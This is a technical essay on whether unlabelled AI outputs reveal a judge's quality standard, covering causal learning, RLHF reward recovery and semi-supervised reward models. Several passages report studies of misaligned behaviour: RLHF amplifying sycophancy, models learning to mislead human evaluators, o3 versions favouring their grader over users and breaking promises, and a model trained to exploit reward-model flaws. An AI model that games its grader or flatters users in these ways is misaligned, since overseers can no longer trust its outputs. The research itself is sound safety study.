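Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested how much unlabelled causes and effects help in practice. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, their most reliable method raised accuracy from 53% to 72% on a heart disease dataset and from 63% to 66% on a diabetes dataset. Swapping the roles of causes and effects made their methods worse, as the theory predicts. However, a standard method that ignores causal structure reached 75% on heart disease.

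Moore and colleagues extended the analysis to general causal graphs. Besides the label's causes and effects, these graphs include its "spouses", which don't affect the label but share an effect with it. For example, the strictness of a test suite affects the log but not whether the program works. Spouses alone carry no information about how to predict the label, but they help a learner interpret the effects, so the useful distribution becomes P(effects | causes, spouses).

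They tested this on artificial data with 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples:

| What the input contains | Accuracy with labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data | Gain if all the data had labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 62.7% | 0.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Causes and effects | 74.9% | 16.2 points | 22.2 points |
| Causes, effects and spouses | 70.3% | 22.1 points | 27.7 points |

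The gains are for Moore and colleagues' methods, which used the correct causal graph. In the last two rows, the causes affect the effects only through the label. On two real biomedical datasets, where they had to estimate the relevant part of the graph, the better of their two methods gained about two points.

The order of events in an agent's record helps to separate causes from effects, but a test log can be both. If the agent reads the log and then changes the code, the log is an effect of the old version and a cause of the new one. A judge who treats that log as evidence about the delivered program is relying on a test of an earlier version.

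## Whether training ties outputs to the standard they are judged by

The causal view separates beliefs about how a policy writes from beliefs about what counts as good. One defence of this was that the standard stays the same when the policy changes. But developers often train a policy by having a judge score its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. This moves the output distribution towards the judge's standard, so unlabelled outputs may provide evidence about that standard even if each output determines its own quality.

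### How a standard reaches the outputs

Suppose a company wants its chatbot's answers to be at most 100 words long, and its judge fails longer ones. Cutting a 150-word answer to 90 words changes its mark, so for a single answer, the text affects the mark. Raising the limit to 200 words would also change the 150-word answer's mark, but not its text. If the company then retrains the chatbot under the new limit, its next answers will tend to be longer. The standard has then affected the distribution of outputs, although no mark has changed the answer it was given to. This doesn't create a causal cycle, because the marks on old answers shaped the policy that wrote the new ones.

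Many answers would stop just short of 200 words and few would go over, so someone who had never heard of the limit might find it by counting words. A policy can learn such a limit through training, which puts it in much the same position as the writers in the earlier example, who knew the clerk's limit.

Both parts of the independence assumption, influence and information, are doubtful here. The company can replace the chatbot without changing the standard, but retraining it to a new standard changes the chatbot. Knowing the standard also helps to describe what the chatbot writes. Jin and colleagues make an exception for cases like this, where the mechanisms have evolved together. If the standard is a fixed word limit, only the chatbot adapts, but if developers retrain their reward model on the retrained chatbot's outputs, the standard adapts too.

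Even the ribosome example has a version of this exception. A collection of mRNA strands doesn't show how the ribosome translates them. But if the label is whether the resulting protein works, natural strands are informative, even though the strand still determines the protein. Selection has filtered the strands, because organisms with useless proteins left fewer descendants.

### Reading the rewards back

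For one common form of training, the link between standard and outputs is exact. For a given prompt, let ref(x) be the probability of output x before training, π(x) its probability afterwards and r(x) the reward it gets. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/ref(x))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's judgments supplies r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution:

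π*(x) = ref(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution can be checked in three steps, and the first of them also recovers the rewards:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/ref(x)) + β log Z.
2. Putting this expression for r(x) into the objective turns it into β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π*(x)).
3. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

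The earlier formula for training on agreement is the special case in which the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

Suppose a policy produces three proofs equally often, β is 1, and the judge rejects the first proof and accepts the other two.

| Output | Before training | Reward | After training | log(after/before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with an obvious error | 0.333 | 0 | 0.155 | −0.763 |
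| Correct proof | 0.333 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.237 |
| Proof with a well-hidden error | 0.333 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.237 |

The values in the last column differ from each other by the same amounts as the rewards, and adding log Z (0.763) to each one recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 1. With enough unlabelled outputs from before and after training, someone could estimate both sets of probabilities and work out the judge's scores without seeing any of them.

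But the judge was wrong about the third proof. If that proof had been correct and the judge right, every number in the table would be the same. We can therefore recover the judge's standard, mistakes included, from the distribution, but we can't tell from it that the persuasive error is an error.

The method also needs the probabilities from before training, because a policy never trained on rewards might also produce the three proofs 15.5%, 42.2% and 42.2% of the time. The constant, β log Z, differs between prompts and is usually unknown. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both lead to the same policy. If the judge had accepted all three proofs, or rejected all three, training would not have changed the policy. The outputs can therefore show which proofs the judge preferred, but not whether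 it judged any of them good.

The change that training makes to the policy adds no information about the clean labels for anyone who can already consult the judge. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An output that the judge passes then has an 82% chance of being good. Inferring from the trained policy that the judge would pass an output gives the same 82%, and another million outputs won't raise that figure. The original policy may still contain information about the clean labels that the judge's verdicts don't, but that information was there before this training started.

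### From the ideal case to trained models

Actual training stops short of the optimum, and nobody can list all possible outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward in practice. They trained two small language models to produce less toxic text, then fitted a new reward model to score the trained models' outputs higher than the original models'. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

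The method used non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the original as bad ones. It therefore relied on sorting by toxicity, so this isn't a clean test of unlabelled outputs. The answer also wasn't unique. Eight of the reward models recovered for the smaller model performed about equally well but gave quite different scores, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text.

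Using a language model's own probabilities as a reward model, as the formula suggests, has another weakness. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), such rewards depend more on superficial features of the wording than those from a reward model with a separate scoring layer, so they often generalise worse, even when both are trained on the same data. The formula is exact for outputs whose probabilities training has fully adjusted, but it gives little information about new ones.

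The same optimum can be used to predict which of a judge's mistakes training will spread. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the change in how often outputs have some feature equals the covariance between that feature and e^(r/β) under the original policy, divided by Z. For the hidden error in the table, this is 0.191/2.146, or 0.089, which matches the rise from 33.3% to 42.2%. Training amplifies an error if the policy already makes it and outputs with the error tend to get high rewards. If the original policy almost never makes the error, moderate training makes it only slightly more common.

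The main example is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score it higher, and agreeable outputs become more common. In the experiments, reward often differed between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and these differences changed behaviour in every set-up tested.

### Policies that learn what their judge likes

A policy that aims for approval and one that aims to do what its developers intended will behave identically wherever the judge rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented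 documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

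One task is weak evidence for a trend, and the documents had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar, though uneven, trend with choices as trivial as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader over users, developers and an invented EU law. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader.

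The result complicates inferring a judge's standard from a policy's outputs. The documents were fictional, so the outputs of a model that followed them reflected the standard it believed OpenAI used, not how OpenAI really grades. On tasks the model has trained on, that belief should mostly be accurate because real rewards produced it, but on other tasks it may not be.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a more extreme case. Researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also did other things that it had learned reward models score highly, although training had never rewarded them. Three of four teams that weren't told the objective uncovered it, using techniques that included studying the model's behaviour, examining its internals and searching its training data.

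Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether a policy can also learn to satisfy a human judge without getting better at the task. They distinguished three rewards: true correctness, the verdicts of people with limited time, and the automatic reward used in training, which stands in for those verdicts. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to check the results.

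After training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On story questions, with a reward model made for that task, evaluators approved 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. They approved 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, and many of the trained model's faulty programs also passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

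The story results have a serious problem. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The policy saw only a short opening extract, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

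The post reports repeating the training with the general-purpose reward model, this time giving both sides the full story, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the stories were truncated again and the other changes kept, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. The post doesn't include reruns of the human study or the programming experiment, although it reports that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

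The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it fits the formula well. A judge without the story can reward only what sounds convincing, and training on its verdicts produced convincing answers. Correct answers became more common with training when the judge had the story and could recognise them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If training adds two rewards together, the formula recovers only their sum, so the outputs wouldn't show which reward had favoured flattery.

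Schölkopf and colleagues use vision to explain what happens when independence fails. The brain assumes that an object's shape doesn't depend on where the viewer stands, and an accidental viewpoint that violates this assumption can produce an optical illusion. A pavement artist creates such an illusion on purpose by painting a pit that looks deep from one spot and flat from elsewhere. Training on a judge's verdicts can have a similar effect, producing outputs that look better to that judge than to someone with a different standard.

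### Outputs shaped by other standards

Suppose a second copy of the policy in the table trains on the verdicts of a proof checker, which rejects both faulty proofs. Its probabilities become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The proof with the hidden error becomes more common after training on the judge's verdicts and less common after training on the checker's. Comparing the two policies' outputs exposes the judge's mistake without anyone labeling those outputs, though the checker in effect supplied labels earlier, during training.

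Shapira and colleagues draw a similar contrast between unit tests or proof checkers, which favour wrong answers only if someone has specified them badly, and learned preferences, whose bias towards wrong answers is a "statistical footprint" of what the raters liked. The distinction isn't always sharp, since two easy unit tests turned out to be a poor standard for programs. Where a good checker exists, a judge can use it directly, so outputs from a policy trained with the checker would be more valuable on questions the checker can't handle, provided that what the policy learned carries over to them.

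The other source can help even if it makes mistakes, as long as they differ from the judge's. In the earlier example, the judge passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and an output it passes has an 82% chance of being good. If a policy trained by another judge with the same error rates also favours that output, and the two judges err independently, the chance rises to 95%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 82%.

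Text written by people is the largest source of training data that no AI judge has shaped. Most writers of textbooks and manuals tried to be right, and editors and readers corrected some of their mistakes. A model that imitates such text therefore becomes more likely to make true statements before anyone scores its outputs. Researchers can also treat the text as evidence of what its writers were trying to do. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extract rewards from the examples that a language model learns to imitate.

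But the people who wrote the training text had many aims, and they shared misconceptions. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Human raters probably hold some of the same misconceptions as the writers, and a language model used as a judge has usually learned from the same text. The errors of both kinds of judge are therefore far from independent of the errors in the outputs.

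Experiments with simulated robots show what a record of people's behaviour can and can't reveal about their standards. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, it can infer that the occupants have been walking around it and want it intact, even though nobody has labelled broken vases as bad.

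Their algorithm considers what a person might want, θ, and asks how probable the observed state of the room, s, would then be. It adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led there:

p(s | θ) = Σ p(past actions and states ending in s | θ)

It then picks the θ that makes s most probable. In small simulated worlds, the robot learned to avoid the vase. It also learned to pick apples after finding some in a basket, and to use up batteries to keep a toy train running. A rule against changing anything would have prevented the last two behaviors.

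The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The person didn't need to be careful to leave the vase intact, so the robot inferred nothing about it and broke it. Human text may similarly reveal little about mistakes that writers rarely had to avoid, such as writing a fluent summary of a paper that doesn't exist.

A preference must also affect the state of the world for that state to be evidence of it. In Shah and colleagues' room, walking on the carpet changes nothing, so the room's state gives almost no evidence of whether people mind it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that would show footprints, and concludes that if the carpet is pristine, the robot can reasonably infer that it should stay off too.

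Shah and colleagues had to give their robot a complete model of how its world works to distinguish what the person had caused from what would have happened anyway. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that model with learned ones and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single observed state. For text, the equivalent would be a model of how people write, including which errors they tend to notice and correct.

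Developers often combine these sources, starting with human text and then training on people's preferences and on automatic tests. If each stage penalises departures from the previous stage's model, the reward formula applies to each stage separately. A developer who saved the model before and after training on the tests could then estimate what the tests rewarded, separately from what the raters liked. Someone with only the final model's outputs can't separate the two.

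## Whether unlabelled outputs improve quality judges in practice

Training can tie a policy's outputs to a standard of quality, but a judge may not learn anything useful from those outputs. Some evidence comes from older prediction tasks, where researchers have compared the effect of unlabelled inputs in causal and anticausal prediction. More direct evidence comes from reward models trained on unlabelled outputs.

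### The record of the 2012 rule

The clearest comparison in the 2012 re-analysis by Schölkopf and colleagues used 31 regression datasets, in which the label is a number. Before analysing the results, they judged seven of the datasets to be anticausal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made no detectable difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if unlabelled inputs had no effect.

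The first p-value is 2/2⁷, the lowest this test can give for seven datasets. The second p-value is weaker evidence, because a test on nine datasets can easily miss a small effect.

Quality labels such as "correct" are classes, and there is less evidence for classes than for numerical labels. In their 2012 analysis of 34 classification datasets, Schölkopf and colleagues judged only four to be causal, and they call their sorting subjective. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one input feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it, so the results can't show whether confounding alone is enough for unlabelled inputs to help.

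Jin and colleagues extended the comparison to published results on language tasks. Unlabelled text improved scores by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 4.23 and 2.05 points respectively. If the 55 causal cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 1.2.

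Jin and colleagues took their studies from a review and from leaderboards, where methods that work are more likely to appear, and they acknowledge possible selection bias. Besides causal direction, the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. Typical causal tasks, such as summarisation and parsing, require a long or structured answer, while typical anticausal ones, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, require a choice between a few labels. Grading a finished AI output is causal by their criterion, but it resembles the anticausal tasks in involving only a few labels.

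Jin and colleagues used a simple cipher to control the causal direction themselves. They replaced each letter of an English corpus with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "cat" became "png". They then corrupted either the English or the cipher text by hiding, moving and inserting words or characters, and treated the corrupted side as the effect. They trained a model to translate in each direction, with and without extra unlabelled text, and scored the translations in BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

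| Corrupted side | Prediction | Score with labelled pairs only | Gain from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| Cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The difference is striking, but the method may have favoured anticausal prediction. The model was trained on the unlabelled text to restore corrupted text, and recovering the clean version from the corrupted one is the anticausal task.

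Jin and colleagues also tested independence of mechanisms itself, using sentences and their translations. If the assumption holds, describing the original before the translation should take less space than the reverse. They estimated the lengths from how well language and translation models predicted the text, and the original-first description was shorter in five of six datasets. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order. In the two English–French datasets, however, the description that started with English was shorter whichever language was the original, so the language seems to have mattered more there than the causal direction.

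The assumption also implies that a model trained on one kind of text should adapt more easily to another kind if its task is causal. In published results, adaptation improved performance by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). If judging finished outputs is causal, this is mildly encouraging for keeping a judge in use after the policy changes.

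### A theorem for increasing functions

These comparisons show a tendency, but they don't explain why independence of mechanisms should produce it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, proved that it does in one simple case. A cause c and an effect e both lie between 0 and 1, and e = g(c), where g is an unknown function that always increases. They express independence of mechanisms as

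Cov[g′, p(c)] = 0

Here g′ is the slope of g and p(c) is the density of the causes. The equation means that causes are no more common where g is steep than where it is flat.

Where g is flat, it maps many causes to a narrow range of effects. Effects are therefore dense in that range, and the inverse function, which maps effects back to causes, is steep there. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the density of the effects and the slope of the inverse have a positive covariance unless g leaves every value unchanged.

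Suppose causes are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and half of all effects lie below 0.2. Because g preserves order, an effect of 0.2 must come from a cause of 0.5. A learner who knows the causes are evenly spread can work this out from unlabelled effects alone, whereas one who assumed g was a straight line from 0 to 1 would guess a cause of 0.2. In the causal direction, the learner sees only evenly spread causes, which are compatible with any increasing g.

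In general, the learner doesn't know how the causes are spread, so it can't tell how much of the bunching in the effects comes from g. Janzing and Schölkopf's method therefore joins the labelled points with straight lines and then bends the lines to be steeper where inputs are dense, by an amount s. If f is the function the learner wants, the total loss over an endless series of predictions is

Var(f′) − 2s Cov[f′, p(x)] + s² Var(p(x))

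- In causal prediction, the covariance is zero. Any bending adds s² Var(p(x)) to the loss, so using the unlabelled inputs in this way does harm.
- In anticausal prediction, the covariance is positive, so a small enough s always reduces the loss. The best value is s = Cov[f′, p(x)] / Var(p(x)).

In the example with evenly spread causes, f′ and p(x) are the same, so the best s is 1 and the loss falls to zero. In other cases, the learner has to estimate s from the labelled points. Janzing and Schölkopf prove a similar result for a different measure of error and a slightly different version of the assumption, but they call their notion of independence "rather simplistic".

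The theorem doesn't cover a judge that labels proofs, because it requires a one-to-one relation between causes and effects, and many different proofs share the label "correct". It shows that independence of mechanisms can make unlabelled data useful for prediction in one direction only. Experiments on judges are needed to measure how large the difference is for AI outputs.

### Reward models that label their own training data

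He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, had about 700,000 pairs of responses with preference labels and hid most of the labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that still have labels.
2. Use it to predict the better response in every other pair.
3. Keep the predictions to which it gives a probability of at least 80%.
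4. Retrain it on those predictions together with the original labels, and return to step 2.

After three rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen most of the way to that of a model trained on all the labels.

| Model | Labels used | Trained on those labels only | After three rounds | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | One sixteenth | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | One quarter | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |

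For Llama3-8B, the method closed 88% of the performance gap between training on a small share of the labels and training on all of them. But the size of that gap depended on how many labels the model started with. He and colleagues gave Llama3-8B fewer labels than they gave Gemma-2B because, with a quarter of the labels, it would have had little left to gain from unlabelled pairs. Each round also retrained the model on the original labels, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

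Self-training did not improve two judges' accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which can expose systematic mistakes. According to He and colleagues, the benchmark's ordinary chat questions favour long responses and the difficult ones favour simple responses, so a judge that favours long responses does well on the former and badly on the latter. After its initial training, Gemma-2B got 36% of the difficult questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing, and three rounds of self-training left this figure unchanged. For PairRM, a small existing reward model that He and colleagues gave no new labels, accuracy on these questions fell from 53% to 43%, although its overall accuracy rose from 58% to 70%.

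Llama3-8B, on the other hand, went from usually wrong on the difficult questions (41% correct) to usually right (59%) by training on its own verdicts. It may have learned better criteria from the pairs it was confident about and applied them to other pairs. For that, it would have needed some grasp of those criteria already, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's initial ability.

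### Learning to write responses before judging them

A reward model can also learn from unlabelled outputs without guessing any labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first trained a language model to write two responses to each prompt, using existing pairs of responses as examples. The objective in this first stage was to maximise

log P(response A, response B | prompt)

The model thus learned to estimate the distribution of outputs for a given prompt, and any useful information in unlabelled outputs should be in that distribution. In a second stage, it learned from labelled pairs to predict which response people preferred.

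GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench when trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a similar reward model trained only on the labelled pairs scored 80.0%. Leaving out the first stage lowered GRAM's score by 3.9 points, so the unlabelled responses account for most of the difference. The rest probably comes from label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less certain of each label.

GRAM also needed fewer labels for a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000 pairs.

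In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the source of the unlabelled responses. Each version of the reward model trained on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, and three of the four had first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs.

| Unlabelled responses | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
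| Summaries only | 74.7% |

About 60% of the largest gain (10.9 of 18.2 points) came from responses that weren't summaries. These responses contain little information about which summaries a policy tends to write, so this part of the gain more likely reflects general practice at reading prompts and responses. The remaining 7.3 points needed summaries, and may reflect either information about quality in the distribution of summaries or more practice with the right kind of text. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations because it changed the topic of the responses but not the competence of the policies that wrote them.

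Wang and colleagues also report that GRAM judged comparably well after the first stage alone, before they had trained it on any preference labels. But the starting model had already been through RLHF, so people's preferences had shaped it.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to GRAM, adds written explanations. A separate model takes a pair of responses and a preference label and explains why the label is right. The reward model first learned from a million labelled pairs with such explanations. It then went through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 unlabelled pairs. In these rounds, the reward model supplied the labels and the separate model supplied the explanations.

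GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a reward model trained on the same labelled pairs without explanations. On JudgeBench, the scores were 81.0% and 76.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the unlabelled pairs, because GRAM-R² also had the explanations and a final round of training on about 40,000 pairs with human-written comments. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations and the reward model has only 8 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed from the larger model to the smaller one.

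### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used no external labels at all. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It gives each possible set a score:

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples with their labels) − number of contradictions

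The constant α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Suppose the examples are the four claims 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 7. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
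| False, true, false, true | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The last set is the easiest to predict, and only the ban on contradictions excludes it. The second set is as consistent as the first, but a model trained on ordinary text associates "true" with correct sums. The word "true" therefore shows which group is which, as the two labelled images did for the clusters of pen strokes.

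With thousands of examples, the algorithm can't try every set of labels, so it builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, shows the model the labelled ones, and adopts the label that the model considers most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples involved and chooses the one with the highest score.
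4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T). The number T shrinks during the search, so the algorithm tolerates steps backwards early on and rarely does so later.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on labels from other sources. They used Llama models that had only been pretrained, which avoids the problem with GRAM's starting model.

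| Task | Accuracy with the algorithm's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

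Without fine-tuning, the models scored close to chance on the maths and helpfulness tasks and about 60% on TruthfulQA. Starting the search from labels that were all wrong lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, so the result didn't depend on the initial labels happening to be right.

Jin and colleagues class predicting an author's attributes, as in the blog task, as anticausal, while a solution's correctness depends on its text. The algorithm came within about one point of the true labels on both tasks. If causal direction decided whether such methods succeed, the algorithm should have done much better on the blogs.

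Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the algorithm to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the hidden correct answer. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. The difference between the poems was consistent and easy for a reader to spot, but mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

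They say the method requires salience, meaning that the model must already have a prominent concept that matches the label. They also credit Farquhar and others with a related criticism that many prominent features can satisfy simple consistency rules, so a method without labels may find one unrelated to truth. An earlier method that relied on consistency alone reached 67% on the maths task and 63% on TruthfulQA. Adding mutual predictability improved results substantially, but the method still favours whichever concept is most salient in the model. If a widespread misconception fits that concept better than the truth does, the labels will probably match the misconception.

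One control experiment supports this reading. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels until the set was as accurate as the algorithm's labels. Models learned less from these labels than from the algorithm's. The algorithm's mistakes were evidently easier to learn alongside the correct labels, perhaps because they fitted the model's understanding of the task. That helps on average, but it also means the judge's remaining errors follow a pattern that a policy trained against the judge could learn to exploit.

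At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues trained reward models for chat assistants. One based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs scored about 79% on RewardBench, 6% better than the same model trained on 512 human labels. Training on 5,000 human labels worked better still, most clearly on two difficult test sets, where the resulting model scored 66% and most of the others scored close to chance.

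### Where the extra accuracy comes from

When a judge labels an output itself, the label depends only on the judge and the output, so it can't add information that neither contained. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing by training on its own verdicts, although it might gain something from the outputs. The improvements must come from the outputs, from knowledge that the judge already had but wasn't using well, or from the additional training.

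Much of the evidence suggests that the improvement comes from what the model had already learned. A model that starts near chance and reaches 77% accuracy without labels must already have learned a good deal about correct mathematics. The failure with the sun poems fits this explanation too, since the model could not have learned an arbitrary preference from any amount of text.

The pretraining text that supplied this knowledge was labelled in the relevant sense. It presumably included forum answers followed by corrections, exercises with worked solutions, and reviews that explain what is wrong with a piece of writing, all of which pair outputs with verdicts. Proponents of the causal view can therefore accept that label-free methods work and still hold that outputs alone carry no information about quality.

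When Wen and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled pairs of outputs from 512 to 5,000, the score of the reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 74% to 79%, and that of a smaller one based on Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 63% to 69%. This could mean that the outputs contain information about quality. But a larger set also gives the model more opportunities to apply what it knows and makes individual mistakes matter less, so the scores could rise as much even if the outputs contained no such information.

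The preference datasets are also poorly suited to revealing a policy's knowledge because they contain only two responses to each prompt, whereas training by majority vote compares many answers to each question. A reward model can still learn general tendencies across many prompts, but two responses give it almost no information about how a policy's answers to any one question are distributed.

### A decisive experiment

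An experiment could separate these explanations by changing who writes the unlabelled outputs while keeping everything else fixed. Every judge would start from the same model and receive the same few hundred labelled answers to mathematics questions. Each would then train on 64 unlabelled answers to each of several thousand further questions, supplied by one of three policies:

- a competent policy, whose most common answer is usually right
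- a random policy, whose answers are spread evenly over plausible values
- a misleading policy, which usually repeats the same wrong answer

A control judge would train for equally long on unrelated text. All the judges would then be tested on the same reliably labelled answers from all three policies. A second run of the whole procedure would replace correctness with an arbitrary standard, such as preferring answers that mention a particular word, chosen so that the policies follow it no more often than chance.

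The explanations predict different results, measured against a judge that trained only on the labelled answers:

| Source of the gain | Competent policy | Random policy | Misleading policy | Arbitrary standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional training | Gain | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain |
| Knowledge already in the judge | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little or none |
| The policy's output distribution | Gain | Little or none | Loss | None |

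More than one explanation could be true at once. If outputs from all three policies improved the judge, but those from the competent policy improved it most, that would suggest the judge used both its own knowledge and the policy's. The published experiments cover only part of this table. Wen and colleagues tried an arbitrary standard, but without any labels showing what it was. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues varied the topic of the outputs but not their reliability.

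A pretrained judge would complicate the result because it can solve many of the questions itself and might mark the misleading answers as wrong. Questions on an invented subject would avoid this. For example, they could concern a new operation on the numbers 0 to 6, in which a ◇ b is the remainder when 3a + 2b is divided by 7. Pretraining would not have taught any judge this definition. The competent policy would give the right result 40% of the time and each of the other six numbers 10% of the time. The misleading policy would instead give the number after the right result (or 0 if the right result is 6) 40% of the time, and each of the other six 10% of the time. Without labels, nobody could tell which policy to trust.

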